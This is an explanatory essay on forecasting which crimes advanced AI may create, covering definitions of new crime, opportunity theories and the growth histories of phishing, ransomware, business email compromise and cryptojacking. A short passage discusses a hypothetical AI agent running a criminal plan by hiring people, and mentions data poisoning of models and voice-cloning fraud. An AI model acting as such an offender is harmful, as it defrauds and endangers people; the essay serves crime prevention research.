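# Forecasting which new types of crime advanced AI will create

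## What counts as a new type of crime?

Forecasting AI crime means predicting which offences artificial intelligence will make possible or common, how fast they will grow, and what the warning signs are. Police forces, governments and criminologists do it because a crime is easier to stop before it becomes established. A car maker can redesign a lock, or a bank can change its checks, while thieves are still learning how to get past them. Much of this work is called horizon scanning, a method companies also use to search systematically for early signs of change.

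Most of these crimes involve generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as sending messages, running code or making payments, so it can carry out part of a scheme as well as write the text for it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, so the developer cannot block criminal use by refusing requests or closing accounts, as it could if it ran the model on its own computers.

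Whether AI has created a new type of crime yet depends on which of at least three meanings of "new" in this field is used.

### Three meanings of "new"

In the strictest sense, a crime is new when a legislature criminalises conduct that was not a crime before. This hardly ever happens with serious crimes. In *Cybercrime's Scope* (2003), the American law professor Orin Kerr quotes a colleague's remark that, car theft aside, every offence on the FBI's list of index crimes was already a crime in the day of William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist. The main exception is Kerr's own subject, computer misuse. From the late 1970s, American legislatures made unauthorised access to a computer an offence because courts had tried to apply theft law to computer misuse and found that it fitted badly. Theft means taking property away from its owner, but copying a file leaves the original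 in place.

English law has the same gap. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors in its guidance *Cybercrime* that confidential information is not property and cannot be stolen. Someone who reads and uses another person's data therefore commits no theft, but probably commits an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. By the time Kerr wrote, all fifty American states and more than forty countries had laws against unauthorised access, but Kerr complained that no one seemed to know what the laws covered.

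A crime can also be new in its method, or modus operandi, while the offence stays the same. Car theft is a clear example. *The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution* (Hammocks, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) follows it through several changes of method, but the charge was still theft. After electronic immobilisers made it hard to start a car without its key, British thieves began fishing keys through letterboxes with a pole and a hook or magnet. When manufacturers introduced keyless entry, thieves switched to devices that pick up and relay the key fob's signal.

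Under the third meaning, an old crime such as robbery counts as new when its target is new. In what researchers call a wrench attack, robbers threaten or beat the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet until the owner gives them access. Hammocks and colleagues mention one in late 2025 that brought in $11 million.

The three meanings overlap, and the third often leads to the first. When people begin to own or depend on something new, existing offences may not cover it. Robbery covered cryptocurrency, but theft did not cover data, and a new branch of criminal law developed as a result.

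### The case that almost nothing is new

Hammocks and colleagues, most of whom work on future crime at University College London, hold that "completely new crime types very rarely materialise". They define crime in legal terms, as a harm brought about by human conduct that the state wants to prevent, partly by threatening punishment, and that special proceedings exist to judge. Under this definition, crime falls into a few broad categories, such as theft, fraud and assault, which barely change. The opportunities for crime do change, meaning the situations in which somebody could commit an offence with acceptable effort, risk and reward, and so do the methods offenders use to exploit them. They argue that large trends in crime mostly come from new ways of committing old offences more easily or on a greater scale. They therefore count AI-generated child sexual abuse material as child sexual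 abuse material, not as a new type of crime.

In *Crime vs. Cybercrime* (2005), the legal scholar Susan Brenner gives a reason why crime categories are so stable. Legislators mostly define an offence by the harm, not the tool. Killing by poison and killing by stabbing, for example, are both homicide. The telephone gave swindlers new ways to commit fraud, which had been illegal for centuries. Brenner concluded that cybercrime is a "method crime", distinct only in its tool, and that traditional offences, revised where necessary, could deal with it.

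If the methods of crime change, someone has to be able to detect the change. Hammocks and colleagues point out that British police have had a scheme for describing methods since 1913, when an officer named Atcherley broke the method of a crime into ten components. Training material for new officers a century later listed ten very similar ones, and the national recording standard requires a crime report to include the method. But much of this information is recorded as free text, and Hammocks and colleagues say that software able to extract it at scale has yet to be developed.

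They add the condition that "novelty is only relevant if it is sustainable". They model changes in crime opportunities on the evolution of species, from which they derive four mechanisms of change, and a mutation that dies out at once has no importance in that model. By the same reasoning, a trick that one gang tries twice and drops would not count as a new type of crime. The rule is sensible for a historian but awkward for a forecaster, who has to decide whether a method will last while only a handful of cases exist.

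The central claim seems right, but part of its strength comes from the definition. If "fraud" covers everything from a forged letter to a cloned voice, no fraud can ever be a new type, however much its scale or its victims change. Hammocks and colleagues support the claim with well-chosen examples but do not count how often legislatures have created offences. They acknowledge that the legal definition is limited because it looks backward. They write that an act has to be known and prevalent before it can become a crime in law, so a wholly new harm cannot qualify when a warning would be most useful. That describes the usual order of events but is slightly too strong, since Britain outlawed the reproductive cloning of human beings in 2001 although nobody had managed it. Hammocks and colleagues cite the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent as a form of offending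 that horizon scanners had to spot before the law had caught up.

The same lag affects crime statistics, because statisticians can count only what they have a category for. The annual crime survey for England and Wales first included fraud and computer misuse in 2016. Collier and Hutchings report in *Cybercrime* that the measured crime rate immediately doubled, and conclude that crime had been moving online without showing up in the data.

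### Crimes that would vanish without the internet

Criminologists had the same argument about the internet, and people now take the same positions on AI. In *Virtual Criminality* (2001), the Australian criminologist Peter Grabosky argued that online crime was mostly "old wine in new bottles". The technology might be unprecedented, especially in its efficiency, but the crime was "fundamentally familiar". Greed drives electronic fraud as it drove older fraud, and Grabosky saw the same thrill of deception in the original Trojan horse as in the malware named after it. He granted that offenders could now reach victims on the other side of the world, which made offenders harder to identify and much harder to prosecute.

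Wanda Capeller argued the opposite in the same journal. According to Alan Norrie's summary in *Dialogue and Debate*, Capeller's argument is that the internet creates new, abstract and systemic forms of criminality, and that criminology needs a new paradigm to deal with them. Yar (2005), in *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'*, took a position between the two after testing routine activity theory, which holds that crime occurs when a motivated offender and a suitable target meet without a capable guardian. Yar found that the theory's core concepts mostly apply online, but not completely, because the theory assumes that people and things converge at a place and a time.

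In the article *What are Cybercrimes?* (winter 2004–05), David Wall suggests settling such cases with an "elimination test" of what would happen to the crime if the internet were taken away. If offenders would simply go back to the telephone or the post, the crime is a traditional one. If the behaviour would continue, but less often and across fewer countries, Wall calls the crime a hybrid. If it would disappear, it is a "true" cybercrime. Wall's list of true cybercrimes includes spam and phishing, the use of fake messages to obtain passwords or bank details.

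Governments now use a simpler split between cyber-dependent and cyber-enabled crimes. British prosecutors define a cyber-dependent crime as one that people can commit only with computers or similar devices, where the device is both the tool and the target. Hacking and spreading malicious software are the standard examples. A cyber-enabled crime is a traditional crime, such as fraud, whose scale or reach computers increase. The Crown Prosecution Service, which last updated its guidance in June 2026, still uses this distinction.

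The elimination test, which classifies a crime by whether it would still exist without the internet, gives different results depending on how narrowly the crime is described. Wall treats phishing as a true cybercrime that would disappear without the internet, while the prosecutors' guidance lists it as a cyber-enabled fraud. Neither is wrong, because phishing requires a network if it is described as sending fake emails, but is as old as banks if it is described as tricking people out of their bank details. The test does not specify how narrow the description should be.

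Collier and Hutchings find older counterparts even for crimes that are supposedly purely digital. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a website until nobody can use it, resembles a protest that blocks a doorway or the sabotage of a telephone line. Ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, resembles older forms of ransom, and unauthorised access resembles trespass. A law-journal survey, *Computer Crimes*, argues instead that viruses, worms and denial-of-service attacks generally have no traditional counterpart and therefore need special legislation. The difficulty of agreeing on a counterpart gives this view some support, since an offence with several loose analogues may have no close one. The essay *What is cybercrime?* observes that Canada's Criminal Code places unauthorised use of a computer beside theft, although breaking and entering would seem the closer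 match.

The analogies show that the motives and many of the harms are familiar, so what criminologists know about preventing the old crime may work on the new one, but they do not show that old law will be enough. Kerr's history is better evidence on that question than any analogy, because courts tried applying the old law to computers and legislatures then replaced it.

### Where AI enters a crime

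AI can play four roles in a crime: tool, target, context and offender. The most common is tool. Campedelli, in *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), finds that most of the literature treats AI as an instrument, with humans organising the crime and taking the proceeds. Marie-Helen Maras, in *AI crime*, a survey for a United Nations research institute, gives the example of grandparent fraud, in which an elderly person gets a distressing call that seems to come from a grandchild who is in jail or hospital and needs money. Victims have reported recognising the voice, and investigators have suspected voice cloning in some of these cases.

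AI is the target when offenders attack the system itself. Maras's examples include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that developers use to train a model. The context role is easy to overlook because the crime may involve no AI whatever. Suppose a swindler takes deposits for an AI trading robot that does not exist. What makes the swindle work is the victims' belief about what AI can do. (Maras has a different category here, for illegal content such as AI-made abuse images, but an offender who makes such images is using AI as a tool.)

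AI's role as offender is the contested one. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers an AI agent that runs a criminal plan by hiring people for separate tasks, some of whom may not know they are taking part in a crime. If a human user ordered the plan, the agent is arguably still a tool, however elaborate. If nobody did, the legal definition of crime becomes hard to apply, because it requires harm caused by human conduct. *Deviant Machines* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that crimes by AI raise problems of agency and attribution that crimes with AI or against it do not. Maras lists crimes by AI as something to expect.

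Wall's test, which considers what would remain of a crime without the technology, also works for AI. Grandparent fraud would continue without voice cloning, though the impersonations would be less convincing. Data poisoning would not exist without AI, because there would be no model to poison. The test has the same weakness here, since a prosecutor might still charge data poisoning as damage or unauthorised access.

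### A working definition

From here on, a new crime means a method of offending, or a kind of target, that offenders had not used before and that lasts. "Lasts" means that people other than the first users adopt it and cases keep appearing after the first cluster. The harm must be one that the law already punishes or that legislators could plausibly move to punish, so a new crime can count before a statute covers it. "Crime type" keeps its legal meaning, a category of offence such as fraud or extortion. The creation of a new statutory offence is a separate event with its own date.

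Whether AI will have created a new crime by 2030 depends on what "new" means. If it means a new legal category, the forecast is about what legislatures will do. The record since Blackstone suggests they are unlikely to add a new central offence, and narrower statutes will usually come after the harm has spread. If it means a new method, the answer is already yes, but that is not very informative because offenders constantly try new methods. The hard part is predicting which few will last. If it means a new target, the forecast depends less on criminals than on what everyone else adopts. For example, thieves could not steal from cryptocurrency wallets until people kept cryptocurrency in them.

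The choice of definition also determines which evidence can prove a forecast wrong. A police force that records crimes by legal category will count a cloned-voice scam as fraud, so a forecaster could correctly predict a surge in these scams without the official figures ever showing it. Maras reports that no standardised system for collecting data on AI crime exists worldwide, and that there are no agreed categories for it.

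## How do opportunity theories explain where new crimes come from?

Criminologists who study future crime mostly look at situations rather than offenders to explain which new methods of offending last. Their opportunity theories treat a crime as an event that needs certain conditions. In *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime*, Miró-Llinares and Moneva (2020) admit that these theories neglect the offender, but value their precision and practical use in prevention. The theories are also practical for forecasting because a new payment system or a cheaper tool is often visible before anyone abuses it, while nobody can measure how greedy people will be next year.

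### Why crime can rise without more criminals

The best-known opportunity theory is routine activity theory, which the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out in 1979 in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends*. They wanted to explain why the reported burglary rate rose by 200 percent and the robbery rate by 263 percent between 1960 and 1975, even though American city dwellers became better educated and fewer of them were poor in the 1960s. If poverty were the main cause of crime, crime should have fallen.

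Cohen and Felson argued that most predatory crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and no capable guardian at the same place and time. The guardian is seldom a police officer and more often a neighbour, a shop assistant or somebody who happens to be at home. A change in targets or guardians can therefore raise the crime rate even if the number of would-be offenders stays the same. Cohen and Felson "take criminal inclination as given", assuming that there are always enough willing people around, though they do not deny that social conditions affect people's motives.

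Their evidence came from the United States, where the share of households with nobody home at eight in the morning grew by almost half between 1960 and 1971, as more married women took jobs and more people lived alone. Burglars increasingly targeted these empty homes. Between 1960 and 1975, daytime burglaries of homes rose from 16 to 33 percent of all burglaries, while burglaries of commercial premises fell from 60 to 36 percent. An increase in the number of burglars would not by itself explain this shift.

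Targets were changing too. The lightest television in the Sears catalogue weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970. In 1975 thieves took $26.44 worth of vehicles and parts for every $100 Americans spent on them, but only 12 cents' worth of furniture and similar household goods per $100 spent.

Cohen and Felson also built a yearly measure of how many households were likely to stand empty and compared it with five crime rates from 1947 to 1974. All five rose with it, even after they allowed for unemployment and the age of the population. This is weaker evidence than the burglary figures, because many other things also rose in postwar America.

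It matters to forecasters that women went to work and manufacturers made lighter televisions without intending to cause crime. If Cohen and Felson were right, a new crime is often a by-product of an earlier, harmless change in how people live.

### Which targets suit offenders

The usual checklist for what makes a target suitable is VIVA, which stands for value, inertia, visibility and access. The university textbook chapter *Environmental Criminology* defines value as what the offender stands to gain, and inertia as the physical obstacles, such as the weight of an object or the strength of a person. Visibility is the target's exposure to offenders, and access is how far its position raises or lowers the risk of an attack. Money in an online bank account has no weight, which helps to explain why fraudsters like it. An AI agent with permission to spend its owner's money might also be a suitable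 target.

*Hot Products* (Clarke, 1999), a report for the British Home Office, found that theft concentrates on relatively few products, which tend to be concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable (CRAVED). Burglars of homes preferred jewellery, cash, stereos, televisions and video equipment, while shoplifters took cassettes, cigarettes, alcohol and fashionable clothes. The list of goods is dated, but the six criteria still apply, and a designer can use them to assess a product before it goes on sale.

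Disposability, meaning how easily stolen goods can be sold, has no counterpart in VIVA. It matters a good deal for crime involving data, because a thief can copy a million customer records in an afternoon and still earn nothing if no buyer wants them.

Neither list gives weights to its criteria, so neither can be used to predict the theft rate of a product that scores high on four criteria and low on two. A product's score also depends on who is stealing. Clarke found that joyriders, thieves who sell whole cars and thieves who sell parts choose different cars.

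### Effort, risk and reward

Rational choice theory offers a way to weigh one feature of a crime against another, which the checklists lack. Ronald Clarke, who wrote the report on hot products, developed it with Derek Cornish in the 1980s. They assume that offenders, even when deciding hastily, weigh the effort and risk they see in a crime against the reward they expect. Hammocks and colleagues add that a new method can spread by improving only one of the three. An easier method may replace an older one even if it brings in no more money.

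A simple example shows how much a fall in effort can do. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a swindler phones strangers and persuades one in every hundred to hand over money. Write p for the success rate, L for the loss a victim suffers and c for the cost of a call, mostly the caller's time. On average a call pays when

p × L > c

If a swindler's calls cost 5 dollars each and 1 in 100 succeeds, a victim must lose more than 500 dollars for the scam to be profitable, so the swindler ignores anyone with less than that to lose. If software makes equally persuasive calls for 20 cents each, the break-even loss drops to 20 dollars.

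The number of additional people this exposes depends on how money is distributed. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 adults, 10,000 could lose more than 500 dollars to such a call and 70,000 could lose more than 20. Before the software, 10,000 people were worth calling, and the swindler could expect 100 victims. Afterwards, 70,000 are worth calling, and the same swindler with the same script can expect 700. As in Cohen and Felson's result, crime rises without more offenders, but here the cause is a cheaper method of offending rather than emptier homes. The 600 extra victims each lose less than 500 dollars, so they are probably less likely to go to the police, and recorded fraud would rise by less than actual fraud.

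A more convincing voice would also lower the break-even loss, but doubling the success rate to 2 percent would only halve it, while the software cut it by a factor of 25. To raise the break-even loss of a 20-cent call back to 500 dollars, banks and phone companies would have to cut the success rate from one call in 100 to one in 2,500.

The sum so far leaves out punishment. Let q be the chance that a given call leads to the swindler's conviction, and F the cost of the punishment in money terms. A call now pays when

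p × L > c + q × F

Suppose the chance of punishment per call, q, is one in 100,000 and the cost of that punishment to the offender, F, is 200,000 dollars. Punishment adds 2 dollars to the expected cost of every call. This raises the break-even loss from 500 to 700 dollars for the 5-dollar call, and from 20 to 220 dollars, eleven times as much, for the 20-cent call. When the work itself costs almost nothing, the threat of punishment becomes most of the cost, so enforcement has more effect on an automated crime than on a laborious one. But this only works if the police can reach the offender. For a swindler in a country whose police ignore fraud against foreigners, q is close to zero and the break-even loss for the 20-cent call is close to 20 dollars again.

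Real offenders do not do this arithmetic. The example also assumes that people are as easily fooled by the seventh scam call of the week as by the first, and that the swindler can collect and move the money, which is often the limiting step. It shows which crimes become worth trying, but not how much they will grow.

### Four routes to a new opportunity

The swindler's opportunity changed because a tool became cheaper, which Hammocks and colleagues distinguish from other ways opportunities change. They call their four evolutionary mechanisms space-driven, utility-motivated, pressure-driven and attraction-led. They track methods of offending rather than offenders, so they make no distinction between existing offenders learning a new method and new offenders introducing it. Unlike species, methods can spread within one generation, because offenders talk to and copy each other.

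**Space-driven** change comes from lasting differences between places. Burglars in Florida have reached the backs of riverside houses by boat, and burglars in British suburbs have climbed over fences using wheelie bins. Hammocks and colleagues infer from such cases that when one place comes to resemble another, it is likely to see the same crimes. A forecaster in a country about to introduce instant bank transfers should therefore study fraud in countries that already have them.

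**Utility-motivated** change happens when offenders find a better way to exploit a setting that has stayed the same. Phishing is one of the paper's examples. In 1995 the program AOHell automated tricking the internet provider AOL's customers out of passwords and card details. Later offenders added fake websites, and then messages aimed at particular people. The goal was the same throughout. To anticipate this kind of change, a forecaster watches for tools that lower the skill an offence needs, increase its scale or reduce the offender's risk. The cheap phone call is an example, as is most of what people fear from generative AI.

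**Pressure-driven** change begins when something blocks an old method of crime. The standard example is chip and PIN. Once shops asked for a PIN, a stolen card was of little use at the till, and fraud moved towards purchases that require no PIN, such as those made online. Forecasters need to work out where each new defence leaves a gap, for instance which check offenders will attack next if banks stop trusting voices on the phone.

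Pressure can also come from a shock, as when the Covid-19 pandemic took people off the streets and created a market in fake protective equipment. Hammocks and colleagues use British drug law to argue that it can also come through a chain of events. Britain restricted cannabis in 1928, synthetic substitutes eventually appeared, and a 2016 law banned those, though critics had already warned that bans would push users towards something more dangerous. The example is not a very convincing guide to forecasting, because the substitutes appeared many decades after the first ban.

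In **attraction-led** change, offenders move voluntarily into a neighbouring setting. Drug dealers began selling on online markets while they could still sell on the street. Fraudsters who had posed as charity collectors in person moved to the internet, where they could reach more people at less risk. Hammocks and colleagues think these moves are among the hardest to anticipate, because no change in the old setting gives warning of them. They advise looking for the setting where offending would take the least effort.

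The categories can overlap. Hammocks and colleagues classify wrench attacks on cryptocurrency owners as attraction-led, meaning a voluntary move into the physical world. But they also explain that violence gets around strong digital security, and a robber who uses violence because the encryption is too strong seems to be responding to pressure. Two analysts could easily classify the same crime differently and then monitor different things. The paper's examples are also nearly all historical. They show that the mechanisms can be used to classify past crimes, but nobody has yet tested whether they help predict new ones.

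### Does a blocked crime simply move?

Chip and PIN raises an old problem in crime prevention that criminologists call displacement. Offenders who find one opportunity closed may change their place, time, target, tactics or type of offence, and new offenders may replace those who give up. If this always happened, prevention would not reduce crime, and forecasting would only mean guessing where a fixed amount of crime will occur.

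Clarke, looking back in the journal *Crime Science*, explains why it matters whether opportunity causes crime. If opportunity only affects when and where a determined person offends, removing it moves the crime to another time or place, but if it is a cause, removing it should reduce total crime. The 1976 Home Office study *Crime as Opportunity* did not try to settle the question. Felson and Clarke (1998) were not prepared to say that opportunity is a cause until *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, 22 years later.

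The evidence mostly supports opportunity theories. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of prevention projects and found displacement, meaning that crime shifted elsewhere or took another form, in 26 percent of their observations. In 27 percent, crime also fell in places or among targets that the project had not covered. Where crime did move to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the project achieved. Most of these projects concerned physical places, though, and displacement may well be more common online, because switching websites is easier than switching districts.

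Skill limits which crimes people can commit, both offline and online. A pickpocket who can no longer use stolen cards does not automatically know how to run an online fraud. Hammocks and colleagues cite research suggesting that only offenders who notice the new opportunity and acquire what they need to use it would switch. Cybercrime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of criminal tools and labour, may help more offenders switch, though they expect this to take time. Some crimes also die out when the conditions that sustained them disappear.

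### Do offender and victim still have to meet?

In a 2005 article reprinted in *Crime and Deviance in Cyberspace* (2017), Majid Yar raised the main objection to using routine activity theory online, where offender and target need not converge. A burglar can reach only a limited number of houses in a night, but online every target is equally near, and websites come and go. A town's daily routine of commuting, work and sleep made it predictable when houses would be empty, but Yar saw no such order on the internet.

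Defenders of the theory have replied that offender and target still converge online. Reyns and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that a network connects people even when they are not using it at the same moment. Miró-Llinares went further that year, arguing that the internet makes convergence more likely because an offender can leave a trap that catches victims for months. Miró-Llinares and Moneva give the example of phishing, where nothing happens until the victim opens the email, much as a thief has to be where the loot is. They propose treating forums, inboxes and social networks as "cyber places" that differ, as streets do, in how people interact, who can see what happens and what people come for.

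This reply keeps the theory's vocabulary but somewhat weakens its power to explain crime. In 1979, convergence could explain differences in victimization because some houses were empty at eight in the morning and others were not. If a swindler can reach everybody at any hour, convergence hardly varies and cannot explain why one person becomes a victim and another does not. The notion of cyber places recovers part of the variation, since people spend time on different sites. The rest of the variation has to come from differences in targets and their guardians.

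In *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, Leukfeldt and Yar (2016) tested whether value, visibility, accessibility and guardianship were linked to becoming a victim of six cybercrimes in a sample of 9,161 people. Visibility clearly mattered. The results for accessibility and personal guardianship, meaning people's own ability to protect themselves, varied by crime. Value and technical guardianship, such as protective software, had almost no effect.

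The result for value is roughly what we would expect from the break-even example, although it seems to count against the theory. When an attempt costs almost nothing, an offender has little reason to single out the rich. Another explanation is that offenders often cannot tell online who has money. The result for protective software is also hard to interpret, because some people install it after an attack, and a survey that measures both at the same time may not show which caused the other.

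Other tests are just as mixed. *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* reports that some studies link digital literacy and awareness of online risks to victimisation, while others find that online activity and accessibility do not raise the risk. *Cybercrime Victimisation and Categorization* (Huber, Pospisil and colleagues, 2025) uses a representative Austrian survey and finds that levels of guardianship differ between victims of financial, data and personal cybercrimes. "Cybercrime" is probably too broad a category for a single test. Clarke has long argued that prevention must be specific to one crime, and the same seems to be true of prediction.

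*Artificial Intelligence and Crime in the Context of RAT* (2025), a literature review, found few studies of how well routine activity theory explains AI crime.

### Conditions without dates

Sutton (2018), in *Routine Activity Theory's 'Mindless' Chemistry Meme masquerades as a theory of crime*, argues that the three elements of routine activity theory can exist only after a crime has succeeded. For example, a man in an empty street may seem a suitable target, but if he fights off a robber, he turns out not to be one. If only the outcome can show whether a target was suitable, then it is a truism that crime happens when a suitable target lacks a capable guardian.

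Sutton has a point about single crimes, but the objection is weaker against claims about rates, such as Cohen and Felson's. They could count empty houses without knowing which ones had been burgled, and the burglary figures could have contradicted their theory. A forecaster who wants to avoid the truism also has to define suitability and guardianship in advance by something measurable, such as the cost of a call or the share of banks that delay large transfers.

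Opportunity theory can identify the conditions that make a new crime possible, but not when it will appear. An opportunity can exist for years before anyone uses it, and Hammocks and colleagues accept that some will never become crimes. Offenders have to hear about the opportunity and have the tools, skill and desire to use it. A new tool can also suddenly make an old opportunity usable. For example, grandparents had telephones and worried about their grandchildren long before software could imitate a grandchild's voice.

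In the invented example, an analyst who tracked the price of automated calls could identify the month when it became profitable to call a victim who would lose 20 dollars. But the analyst could not use the theory to predict how long a swindler would take to notice the opportunity, make money and sell the method to others.

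## How did earlier online crimes begin, and how fast did they grow?

The history of online crime provides dates that opportunity theory does not. Five crimes have histories clear enough to compare: phishing, ransomware, business email compromise, covert cryptocurrency mining and premium-rate dialler fraud. For a forecaster, the most useful number is the delay between the first known case and the offence becoming a volume crime, meaning one committed often enough to form a stable part of the statistics. Good statistics do not exist for all five, so this section uses the first year with thousands of cases as a rough threshold.

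The best long series comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which has collected victims' reports since May 2000. The series counts only complaints, and the FBI's *2015 Internet Crime Report* estimated that only 15 percent of American fraud victims report to law enforcement. The centre has also changed its categories several times. Its figures are a better guide to when a crime took off than to how much of it there was.

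### Phishing took off within a year

Phishing began as a way for teenagers to get online without paying. America Online (AOL) charged $3.50 an hour in the mid-1990s, and a stolen password let them charge their time to someone else's account. *Early Phishing* (Rekouche, 2011) is a first-hand account by the hacker who wrote AOHell, the program that automated this kind of password theft. In the summer of 1994, a fellow hacker was posing as an AOL employee and asking new subscribers for their passwords. Only a handful of people did this that year.

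AOHell appeared with its phishing feature in January 1995. AOL staff usually closed a phisher's account within five minutes, but in that time the program could reach 200 to 300 people. It came with a help file for beginners, and Rekouche thinks this ease of use was crucial because it turned people who would never have bothered into efficient password thieves. They used AOHell in thousands of attacks during 1995. By September dozens of similar programs existed, and hundreds followed.

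AOL had unintentionally supplied nearly everything phishing needed. It let people open accounts before it checked their card details, and it put newcomers together in the same chat rooms. Phishers wanted the stolen accounts themselves, so they did not have to sell anything or launder money. The company knew that its easy sign-up produced throwaway accounts, but a vice-president called the policy a business decision whose benefits outweighed the disadvantages.

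Phishing became common in about a year but took about seven to become a serious way of robbing people. Rekouche dates the arrival of organised criminals to roughly the early 2000s. *Detection and Prevention of Smishing Attacks* (2025) dates phishing by mass email to 2001 and spear phishing, which targets particular people, to 2005.

The FBI's complaint figures for phishing are hard to interpret. The FBI's *2018 Internet Crime Report* lists 16,594 complaints in 2015 and 26,379 in 2018. The number then jumped to 114,702 in 2019 and 323,972 in 2021. But the losses that victims reported fell slightly between 2018 and 2021, from $48 million to $44 million, so the average loss per complaint dropped from about $1,800 to $136. This suggests that harm did not grow twelvefold as complaints did. More likely, people received far more phishing messages and reported many that had not fooled them.

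Since 2021, phishing complaints have fallen while losses have risen. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 191,561 complaints in a category that now also includes spoofing, the faking of a sender's address or number. Losses in this category were $216 million, up from about $126 million for phishing and spoofing together in 2021, so complaint counts alone are a misleading measure of whether phishing is in decline.

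### Ransomware waited 24 years

The first known ransomware spread by post in December 1989, when the American biologist Joseph Popp sent out about 20,000 floppy disks presented as information about AIDS. After a while, the program on the disk scrambled the names of the user's files and displayed a demand for $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. The scheme failed as a business. Specialists soon gave away tools that undid the damage, and police arrested Popp.

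Popp's program was technically weak, but that problem did not last long. In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described how an extortionist could use public-key encryption, which locks data with one key and unlocks it with another, to make victims' files unrecoverable without the extortionist's help. Their paper accurately forecast the method 17 years early.

Collecting the money was harder. Between about 2005 and 2012, extortionists tried online payment services, premium-rate text messages and prepaid vouchers, all of which depended on companies that could block or trace a payment. In September 2013, a gang released CryptoLocker, which combined strong encryption with payment in bitcoin. The US Justice Department later cited estimates that it had infected more than 234,000 computers by April 2014 and victims had paid more than $27 million in its first two months. In mid-2014,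 an international police operation shut down the network that spread it, but imitators had already appeared.

The usual explanation, that earlier ransomware lacked cryptocurrency, is mostly right, but the timing fits only loosely. Bitcoin had existed since January 2009, more than four years before CryptoLocker, and the gang accepted vouchers as well. CryptoLocker also spread through a large network of computers that criminals had already infected, whereas Popp had to send his program by post. Cryptocurrency probably mattered even more later, when ransoms grew from hundreds of dollars to millions, which would be impractical to pay in prepaid vouchers.

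The FBI received 1,402 ransomware complaints in 2014, according to Security Magazine's *FBI report says ransomware complaints doubled in 2015*, and 2,453 in 2015. The number reached 2,673 in 2016, according to the FBI's *2016 Internet Crime Report*, then dropped to 1,493 in 2018. It rose to 3,729 by 2021, although someone looking at the earlier figures in early 2019 could reasonably have concluded that ransomware was fading. The average reported loss also rose, from about $660 in 2015 to about $13,200 in 2021.

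The change came from attackers targeting organisations instead of households. In May 2021 an attack led Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast, to shut its pipeline for several days. The company paid about $4.4 million, part of which the government later recovered. That payment was larger than all the ransomware losses in the FBI's figures for 2018. In July another group attacked the software company Kaseya and, through it, hundreds of other businesses. Lusthaus (2025) describes the groups behind the two attacks, DarkSide and REvil, as highly professional networks that resemble firms.

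Ransomware has since levelled off in the FBI's figures, with 3,611 complaints and $32 million in losses in 2025. The FBI warns that the loss figure is too low, because it normally leaves out lost business and repair costs, and some victims report no amount. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted more than $1 billion in ransoms worldwide in 2023, many times any annual total the FBI has published. Its count fell by about a third in 2024. Police have broken up several groups, including BlackSuit in 2025, but the FBI also identified 63 new variants of ransomware that year. Enforcement seems to have limited the crime without coming close to ending it.

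### Business email compromise needed a better story

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a supplier, manager or lawyer, often from a hacked email account, and gets a company to send money to the wrong bank account. The FBI received the first complaints in 2010, from American companies with long-standing suppliers in Asia. Fraudsters had told the companies, by email, phone or intercepted fax, to pay their invoices into a new account.

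The technology the fraud needed already existed in 2010. Companies did business by email and paid by bank transfer. The fraudsters also needed accounts to receive the money, and they could find people to provide them. The FBI notes that victims of romance and lottery scams may pass on money without knowing it is stolen.

In 2013, fraudsters began to impersonate chief executives and finance directors, telling the companies' employees to make urgent payments. The fraud no longer required the victim to have a foreign supplier, so many more companies became targets. In 2015 the FBI received more than 8,000 complaints about this fraud and a similar one against individuals, with losses of nearly $275 million. Fraudsters also posed as lawyers that year, and by 2016 some were asking for employees' tax forms instead of money.

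Losses then almost doubled each year, from $360 million in 2016 to $675 million in 2017 and $1.3 billion in 2018. The 2017 figure comes from eWeek's *FBI Internet Crime Center Reports $2.7B in 2018 Fraud*. Growth then slowed, with losses reaching $2.4 billion in 2021 and $3.05 billion in 2025. Complaints rose much less, from 20,373 in 2018 to 24,768 in 2025, after falling below 20,000 in 2020 and 2021. Most of the growth in losses since 2018 comes from the average loss per complaint, which roughly doubled from about $64,000 to $123,000, not adjusted for inflation.

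Faster reaction by banks may be part of the reason. In February 2018 the FBI set up a team that asks banks to freeze stolen transfers before the thief can move the money on. By the end of that year the team had recovered $193 million, or 75 percent, of the $257 million lost in the 1,061 cases it handled. The recovered money was only about a seventh of all the business email losses that victims reported that year. In 2025 the team froze 58 percent of the money in 3,900 cases. The lower rate does not show that the team has become less effective, because the cases included more account takeovers, in which a thief can send fifty or more transfers at once.

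### Two crimes that lost their income

Mining earns new cryptocurrency by doing calculations, which use a lot of electricity. In covert mining, often called cryptojacking, an offender makes other people's computers do the work. Antivirus companies described such malware in 2011. The sums were small at first. In 2013 a gaming company, ESEA, admitted that its software had secretly mined bitcoin on customers' machines, bringing in less than $4,000.

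Covert bitcoin mining on ordinary computers earned almost nothing because specialised machines had taken over. Monero, a cryptocurrency launched in 2014, could be mined on ordinary processors and hid who was paying whom. In September 2017 a service called Coinhive offered website owners a few lines of code that mined Monero on visitors' computers, in return for 30 percent of the proceeds. Coinhive presented the code as an alternative to advertising, but hackers soon put it on other people's websites. The security company Symantec blocked 16 million covert-mining attempts in 2017 and 69 million in 2018.

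Cryptojacking declined almost as fast as it had grown. Symantec's monthly count halved between January and December 2018. Over the same months Monero lost about nine-tenths of its value, so the crime no longer paid well. Coinhive, the easiest tool for it, did not close until March 2019, though many accounts treat the closure as the end of the boom. Coinhive gave Monero's price as one reason why it could not continue.

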